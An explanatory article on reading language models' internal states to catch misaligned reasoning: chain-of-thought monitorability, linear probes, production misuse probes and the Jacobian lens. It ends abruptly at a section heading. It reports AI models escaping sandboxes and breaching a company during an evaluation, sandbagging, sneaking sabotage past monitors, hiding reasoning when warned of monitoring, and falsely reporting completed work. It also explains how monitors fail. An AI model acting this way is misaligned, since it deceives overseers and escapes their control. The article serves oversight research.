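# Reading a model's internal states for misaligned reasoning, and keeping what is read from attackers

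## Reasoning a model does not write down

Interpretability research studies what a trained model computes internally, rather than what it outputs. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, researchers have built tools that convert the model's internal numbers at a given moment into a readable score, a list of words or, with some newer tools, a passage of text. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from safety work, because a language model can carry out a step of reasoning without writing it down, and an overseer who has only the text will miss it.

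### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all of today's leading models are Transformers. In a Transformer, tokens pass through a stack of layers from lowest to highest, and each layer applies its own mathematical operations (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*). For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation, which is the model's internal state at that point. After the top layer, the model produces the next token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Training sets the operations, and no engineer decides what a given activation will represent.

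*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own Claude models, gives a short example. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". It has to identify the animal to answer, but the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers found the word partway through the model's layers with the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say later. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6". This swap is stronger evidence than the lens reading that Claude used the pattern to reach its answer, because replacing a pattern that merely accompanied the computation would not have changed the answer.

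An unwritten reasoning step can be unrelated to the text the model is writing. When the same researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, Claude wrote out the sentence, and the lens returned "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

### Why overseers read the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while reasoning, before its final answer. Researchers adopted it because it makes models better at hard problems, and it is useful for oversight for the same reason. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce a token. If that token records an intermediate result, the model can read it back in at the first layer and continue from there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is the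 only way information can pass from a later layer to an earlier one in a Transformer. For a hard enough task, then, the model has to use its own text as working memory. People can usually follow that text because the model learned language from human writing.

Models also tend to reason in text when they could do without it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) reported that models often failed to keep a piece of information out of the chain of thought even when instructed to. Developers of reasoning models have also mostly rewarded the final answer and not the chain of thought, so the chain of thought can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues collect cases in which models about to misbehave wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage".

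Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition comes from the *Technical primer* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier model as the overseer of another, to review its actions and the reasoning text behind them. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count live monitoring, auditing a model before deployment and investigating incidents afterwards as parts of oversight.

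Investigators have already relied on written reasoning in a real incident. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system that reads internal activity, reasoning and tool use. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is a lot of warning, though replaying a known incident is a fairly easy test.

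Watching only a model's actions is a weaker substitute for reading its reasoning than it sounds. AISI ran simulated sandboxes in which the monitor saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated operations.

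### How written reasoning fails an overseer

The most common failure is that a model leaves out part of its reasoning. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. When the researchers rewarded the models for picking wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

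How serious this problem is depends on what counts as an omission. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Korbak objects that too many of these studies use questions easy enough for the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. He argues that models are more faithful on hard tasks. Both points are fair, but neither is reassuring about harmful acts that take little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the most serious harms may not require difficult reasoning, and that even on a hard task a model may write down the benign part of its reasoning and omit the incriminating part.

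A plausible chain of thought can also mislead the monitor that reads it. In one security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It failed to flag 19% of them when it saw only the action log, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the result shows that adding the chain of thought can make a monitor miss more violations, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

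A model's chain of thought can also drift away from legible English. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, favours whatever text leads to a correct answer, even if people cannot read it. Korbak observed in 2025 that models were already using words in idiosyncratic ways, though he could not say how much this hindered monitoring. If developers also reward a model for satisfying the monitor that reads its chain of thought, the chain of thought becomes a poorer guide to what the model will do.

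Finally, the reasoning can move into the activations. This happens when a model becomes able to do more within a single pass through its layers, and it can also happen by design. Kahn explains that a looped Transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before producing any text. This design saves computing power and removes the bottleneck that made models write down their intermediate steps.

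### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly available model at the time, on September 3, 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

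OpenAI noted that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade, so the evidence shows more about whether Astra can evade than whether it is inclined to. In the company's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that Astra can hide mainly what it can do with little reasoning. OpenAI still concluded that the results reinforce the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

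OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the non-adversarial loss to Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they leave out evidence a monitor needs. When Astra reasons at length, the gap with Sol mostly closes, except in a few test sets. In some of those, testers had influenced Astra's answer, and it wrote a rationale that sounded independent instead of acknowledging the influence.

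Models' control over the text of their reasoning has changed more sharply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, argues that a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. Six months later, among chains of thought of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, testers told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought but still answered correctly.

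In an external test of Astra, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps, using the time a person needs to solve it as the measure of difficulty. OpenAI reports the result as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, at a 50% success rate. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's December report put Astra at about 40 minutes and no earlier model above about 6. The two sets of figures differ, but both show a large gap. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases of unclear meaning, though a reader could generally still follow it.

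One experiment comes closer to showing that a model is inclined to keep reasoning out of its chain of thought. OpenAI asked Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed attacks, though it had caught every attack when Astra was not warned. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack even with the warning.

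Some of the public argument has been about architecture. Astra uses looping in part of its design, and several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent for other companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring might grow harder for reasons that did not depend on such changes. Two months later, Pachocki and a team of OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does a base model that predicts text better. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. These findings partly support both sides, but the team forecasts overall that models will become harder to monitor through their written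 reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated.

### Misaligned reasoning, and who wants to see it

Misaligned reasoning is reasoning towards an end that the developer or user would reject, such as deceiving a grader or hiding a goal. OpenAI's "impossible" coding tasks produced a mild example. When Sol cheated on these tasks, it tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modular coding. OpenAI considers this difference consistent with motivated reasoning, and not necessarily deliberate concealment.

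In misuse, the harmful goal comes from the user rather than the model, as when a user asks for help with a cyberattack and an obedient model provides it. The developer would reject that goal too, but an overseer can start looking for misuse in the request, even if the user has disguised it. Misaligned reasoning may leave no trace outside the model's activations, which is the reason to read them. Two methods for doing so are the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into prose.

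The developer trains the model and holds its weights, so it can inspect any activation. An outside auditor, such as AISI, sees what the developer agrees to provide. The user sees the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. An attacker is anyone who wants to get the output of these tools without permission, such as a thief, a dishonest insider or a rival company. The model is also a party, because its behaviour can change once it has information about the monitoring, as Astra's did with the decoy.

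A tool that reveals a model's hidden reasoning to an overseer also reveals it to anyone else who has the tool's output. Output that exposes a plan to cheat may also contain a user's secrets, dangerous knowledge or the developer's methods.

Written reasoning already poses a smaller version of this problem. It can repeat private data, and competitors can use it for distillation, training one model on another's outputs or reasoning to copy its abilities. Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of doing this with chains of thought, and a model that hides part of its reasoning is harder to copy. Developers and auditors already disagree about access. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process its models' full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. According to Exame, AISI replied that the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder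 to compare.

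## Probes that score internal states

The simplest way to read a model's activations is with a probe, a small classifier that takes them and returns a single score for one property, such as whether the model is deceiving someone. The score comes with no explanation. A probe's main advantage is that it needs very little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. This makes it practical for a developer to score every token of every conversation, which would take far more computation with a second language model.

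### How a linear probe works

Researchers start with examples that they know have or lack the property. For deception, they might use replies that a model gave when told to deceive and replies that it gave when told to be honest. They run the model over these texts, save each token's activation at a chosen layer, and label it 1 for deceptive or 0 for honest.

An activation, written h, usually contains thousands of numbers. A linear probe has a list of weights of the same length, written w, and one extra number called the bias, b. Its score for a token is

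w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b

where d is the length of the list. Suppose that an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and that the weights were (1.5, 0.5, −2) with a bias of −0.5. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5, or 1. In geometric terms, w picks out one direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

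The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 1 becomes about 0.73. To fit the probe, a program computes this probability p for each labelled example and adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. This quantity, the cross-entropy loss, is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The whole procedure is ordinary logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, since a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples could otherwise memorise the examples. The language model itself does not change at any point.

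Some of the probes below pass the activation through a small neural network first, or learn which tokens to weight most heavily, so they are not strictly linear. They work on the same principle as linear probes and have most of the same problems.

### From token scores to an alarm

A conversation can have thousands of tokens, each with its own score, but an overseer needs one verdict. The obvious ways to combine the scores are to take their mean or their maximum, and either can give a badly wrong verdict.

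In an invented example, a probe scores each token of a reply and raises an alarm if the overall score is above 0. One reply has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 consecutive deceptive tokens score 5 and the rest score −1. The mean is −0.88, so using the mean would miss the deception, while using the maximum, 5, would catch it. But the maximum would also raise a false alarm on an honest reply in which one stray token scores 5 and the other 999 score −1. A rolling mean averages the scores within a short window that slides along the text. With a window of 10 tokens, the highest rolling mean is 5 for the deceptive reply and −0.4 for the honest one, so both are classified correctly. However, this method would miss a real signal that lasted for a single token.

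The overseer also has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad conversations but also flags more harmless ones, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, reasoning that attacks are very rare and Google almost never wants to flag an innocent user.

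Papers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. The AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no developer would use.

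A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how its scores for individual tokens are combined. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained non-linear probes to predict whether seven open reasoning models would go on to give a harmful answer. Across models and types of training data, the average AUROC was 0.925 when they took maxima over the tokens, 0.913 when they took the mean, and 0.72 when they used only the last token. The last-token score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so it depended heavily on where they read it.

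### Probes for deception and for unsafe answers

Much of the current work on deception probes follows a design that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill's team took simple true statements, such as the fact that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and fed each one to the model twice as if it were the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the replies were identical, the probe could separate the two versions only by what the instruction had changed inside the model.

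Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on much more elaborate behaviour, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96. It was surprising that a probe trained on trivia worked at all in these settings, and its success made probes look like a serious option for detecting deception.

Later results are weaker. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. The average AUROC was 0.689. On deliberate underperformance it was 0.518, barely better than chance. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure the model to contradict answers it gives without pressure, it was 0.374, worse than chance.

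The activations nevertheless contained the information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Probes varied in how well they detected things they were not trained on. In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, whereas the choice of layer explained under 3%. The best single probe for general use raised the average to 0.721. Matching a probe to each type of deception raised it to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper bound on the performance to expect.

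Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a developer should decide which kinds of deception it is worried about and train a probe for each. That seems sensible for known problems, but less useful for catching misbehavior that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

Another approach uses probes to predict what a model will do. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), Chan, Yong and Bach gave harmful requests to several open reasoning models and trained a probe on activations from the chain of thought to predict whether the model would refuse or comply in its final answer. They took the activation at the end of each sentence, compressed it to 50 numbers and fitted a logistic regression.

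A monitor's F1 score combines the share of answers it predicted to be safe that were safe with the share of all safe answers that it found. On three benchmarks, for a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe had F1 scores between 69 and 74 out of 100. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the text of the chain of thought, scored between 51 and 55. In a smaller comparison on 60 examples, the probe also outperformed the larger GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as length.

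Part of the reason is that the written reasoning was misleading. A model could note that a request was illegal, say that it should not help, and then help. The probe could also give an early warning, since its predictions became fairly reliable after about half of the chain of thought. But its F1 score was already around 50 before it had seen any of the chain of thought, which suggests that a good part of the signal came from the request.

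The margin over text monitors was smaller for some other models. The probe's F1 scores were 56 and 58 on two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. Chan and colleagues tested only one kind of bad behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, in models whose safety training had worn off during later training on maths and science. Detecting misaligned reasoning in a model that hides a goal of its own is a different and probably harder task.

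### The Gemini and Anthropic probes look for misuse

In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described probes built for commercial use. Both systems are designed to detect users trying to misuse the model, not misaligned reasoning by the model itself. They are still the best available evidence on whether probes can work at the scale of a real product.

Google's probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt, and score whether the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The main difficulty turned out to be length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. They then tested them on long ones. Their figures show what the choice between averages and maxima does on realistic data:

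| Classifier | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Selected probe, highest rolling mean | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

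Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A moving average that gives recent tokens more weight detects the request but also flags three quarters of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that uses learned weights to average over windows of ten tokens, then takes the highest average as its score. It came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the overall error measure (2.64% against 2.04%) at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

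The best results came from combining the probe with Flash. The probe classified the prompts it scored very high or very low, and Flash classified the remaining 8% or so. This had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Google drew on this work for the probes it has since put into its public Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that these methods do little against attackers who adapt to them.

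Anthropic's system protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads every layer of the Claude model and scores the reply as the model writes it. Scoring a reply in progress makes labelling difficult, because a harmful reply may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If the label "harmful" applied equally to every token, training would push the probe to give ordinary openings high harm scores. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by averaging scores over 16 tokens and giving most weight in training to the places with the highest harm scores. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without a penalty.

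When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate language model reads and scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic tested this system for a month starting in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no single attack that worked on all eight target questions.

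These results are good, but they do not transfer directly to misaligned reasoning, mainly because of the training data. Anthropic can write thousands of examples of a person asking about nerve agents, and it knows roughly what the next request will look like. Nobody has a comparable collection of examples of a frontier model sincerely pursuing a hidden goal, so researchers train deception probes mostly on models they have told to lie.

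### False alarms when misalignment is rare

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer monitors 1,000,000 conversations and that the model reasons towards a misaligned end in 100 of them. A probe that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real.

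The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of conversations that are misaligned, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When π is very small, f dominates the result. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, and a test set of a few hundred harmless conversations is far too small even to measure a rate that low.

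The usual remedy is to run a second check on whatever the probe flags. If the second check has the same 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the probe's, it will confirm 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Roughly 45% of the remaining alarms are then real, and a team of people could read all 181. However, the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 misaligned conversations, compared with 10 for the probe alone. The second check can be slow and expensive because it examines only about 1% of the traffic.

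The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the second check made the same mistake on half of the probe's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain and the check would have achieved little. In encouraging work at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a set of attempted attacks, the scores of a probe and a separate language model were less correlated than those of two separate language models. Combining the probe with a small classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. The errors were still not fully independent, as expected of systems trained on the same examples.

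If the second check reads only the text, it may dismiss the most important alarms, those about misaligned reasoning that the model never wrote down. To avoid this, the check would need another way to read the activations.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) gives an idea of the rates a deception probe can currently reach. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, and put them under pressure, for instance with a broken tool or a notice from a supposed authority. They then compared what the agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one case, an agent that could not forward a return label wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name and reported that it had sent the label.

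The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but that figure doesn't show how sharply detection fell at low false alarm rates. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of innocent turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught all 37 deceptive runs in the test set. At 2% it caught 21 of them (56.8%), and at 1% it caught 7 (18.9%). With so few deceptive runs, a handful of different cases would change these percentages a lot, but the drop is still large.

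The false-alarm rate also understates how often a benign run would be flagged, because it applies to each turn and the runs averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about 15% of benign runs. Turns in the same run tend to resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but still well above 1%.

AgentDecept, unlike the other studies, probed a different model from the one that acted as the agent. The agents in the probe test were Gemini models, whose activations were not available, so Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model. Their probe can therefore detect only what another model can infer from the transcript. The test provides very little evidence about whether a probe on the agent's own activations would find reasoning that the agent left out of the transcript.

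### What a score cannot establish

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. The researcher intends this to be deception, but it may be something that only correlates with deception in the training data.

Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type flagged stories and role-play as deceptive, along with some completely honest replies. This is understandable, since the training examples ask the model to pretend. A model writing a villain's lines also says false things on purpose, and it is hard to tell from a score whether it is deceiving anyone. Topic can also cause false positives. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a separate classifier did.

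Probes may also detect an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on four Gemma 3 models, using examples in which the model had been told to lie. In 29% to 41% of these "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer, yet the probes scored them as high as the real lies. The probes had apparently learned to recognise that the model had been told to deceive, whether or not it did. An overseer might want to know that too, but when a model deceives without being told to, there is no such instruction to detect.

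Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but the probe on the largest model fell to chance when the model answered in unfamiliar writing styles. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the AUROC on four other styles averaged 0.979 for one model and 0.983 for the largest. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, and the original probe had relied on style because its training data made this possible.

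Training a probe on more varied styles may not help it detect new kinds of deception. On the largest model Kumar tested, a probe trained on simple false answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on cases where the model contradicted its own beliefs. A probe trained on those cases reached 0.402 on the simple false answers. Reading a different layer did not help. Each kind of deception seems to have its own pattern in the activations, and in these experiments the patterns grew further apart as the models got larger. Kumar's paper is a single-author preprint on one family of models, but its results agree with what Natarajan and colleagues found on another.

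A "truth" probe that scores far below 0.5 on a deceptive model may have learned to read the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the truth, so a low score does not by itself show that the model has learned to hide the truth from the probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained a probe to read the true bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same. The training data therefore cannot show which of the two the probe has learned. With a rival the two are opposites, so a probe that had learned the answer would usually get the true bit wrong and score far below 0.5.

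On a model rewarded in training for lying to rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in the rival conversations, meaning its scores were almost perfectly reversed. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, read the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. The first probe had most likely tracked the expected answer instead of the true bit.

The experiment is limited because the second probe had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may simply have read a stored copy of it. However, the argument about the labels does not depend on the experiment. If two properties always coincide in the training data, a probe's accuracy on similar data cannot show which one it measures. Deception monitors are vulnerable to this problem because examples of real deception are harder to collect than examples of honest behaviour.

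Jayabahu found a related problem with comparing probe scores over time. With one variant of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, a probe retrained for that variant scored 0.080 on the rival conversations, while a probe carried over unchanged from another variant scored 0.986. Both probes had scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations. A developer that retrains its probe for each new model could easily mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

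A probe also cannot show that the model used the information the probe detects. That requires an intervention, such as the swap of "spider" for "ant" described in the previous section, and most probe studies do not include one. Chan and colleagues say that the link they found between activations and answers may be only a correlation.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their probes on harmful replies whose chain of thought had appeared safe. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught roughly 40% of these replies. That is well below what the headline AUROC would suggest, but a monitor reading the chain of thought would have had little evidence of harm in these cases.

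People who try to evade detectors, including probes, can often do so. Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable, and letting outsiders see the probe's scores can help an attacker.

Even when a high deception score is correct, it does not show whom the model is deceiving, about what, or why. An investigator has to look for those details in the model's text. If the model did not write them down, the investigator needs a more detailed readout of its internal states than a score.

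## Tools that translate internal states into words

Three newer tools return words instead of a score. The Jacobian lens returns a ranked list of single words, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) returns a few short paragraphs, and an activation oracle returns an answer to a question the investigator types in. The lens and the NLA need no question or labelled examples, so an investigator can use them without knowing what to look for. However, the longer readouts take more compute to produce and are harder to trust.

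### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the source of the spider example, describes how it works.

At the top of the stack, a Transformer multiplies the final activation by a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, written W_U. This matrix has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary, so the result is a score for each token. An activation from a middle layer is not yet in a form that W_U can read well, because the layers above would still have transformed it. The Jacobian lens replaces all of those remaining layers with a single matrix. For layer ℓ, the matrix is

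J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation for the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation when one number of the earlier activation rises by a tiny amount. E stands for an average, which Gurnee and colleagues took over token positions in 1,000 samples of text.

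Derivatives from a single prompt mix an activation's general tendency to bring up a word with whatever the model is doing with that word in that prompt. Averaging them over many unrelated texts leaves mostly the general tendency.

To read an activation, a program computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

and sorts the results. Here norm rescales the activation, as the model does before its own last step, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, and leaving out norm, suppose that J_ℓ converts the activation (2, 1) into (3, 1). If the rows of W_U for "spider", "web" and "eight" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their scores are 4, 3 and 1, and "spider" comes first.

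Each layer has its own matrix and therefore its own list, so a researcher can follow a calculation from layer to layer. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the list about 70% of the way through the model, followed by 42, and then the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The useful readings come from the layers between the lowest third of the model, where the lists are mostly noise, and the last few layers, where they switch to the token the model is about to write.

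The logit lens and the tuned lens are older tools that work in a similar way. The logit lens applies W_U directly to an intermediate activation, which works well in late layers and less reliably in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a matrix fitted to predict the model's final output. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it tends to show the answer instead of the steps before it, which makes it less useful to an overseer who wants to see those steps.

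### What happens when researchers swap the words

The swap experiments test whether the model uses the concepts that the lens lists. Every token has its own direction in each layer, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. To exchange "spider" for "ant", a program measures how much of each direction the activation contains, switches the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

c = V⁺h
h_new = h + V(c_switched − c)

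V holds the two directions, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which extracts the two amounts from the activation, and c is that pair of amounts.

Replacements like the one that changed "8" legs to "6" worked in most trials. Gurnee and colleagues took 50 factual questions that require an unwritten intermediate step and replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

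Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. This counts against the objection that the direction for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", so that the concept swap simply inserts the new answer. In that case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

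A second experiment used the same replacement in several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. They then tested 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most of the failures came where the original word had appeared only weakly in the lens, so a word that appears strongly is better evidence that the model is using the concept.

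The lens can express only a small part of an activation, never more than 10% of its total variation, but that part seems to be what matters for this kind of reasoning. To test this, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each one into a part the lens can express and a remainder. Swapping the part the lens can express changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder.

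Other processing hardly appears in the lens. When a passage was in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues think a misaligned behaviour could become as routine as continuing a Spanish passage if training reinforced it enough, and could then leave no trace in the lens. They do not claim the lens would reveal every sophisticated plan.

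The lens can also name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", which means planting malicious instructions in text that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A concept with no short name may be spread across many words or not appear at all. The lens also produces a list without grammar, so it doesn't show how the words relate. If "deceive", "user" and "grader" all rank highly, the reader can't tell from the list who is deceiving whom, or whether the model is only considering deception.

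### Nanda's replication

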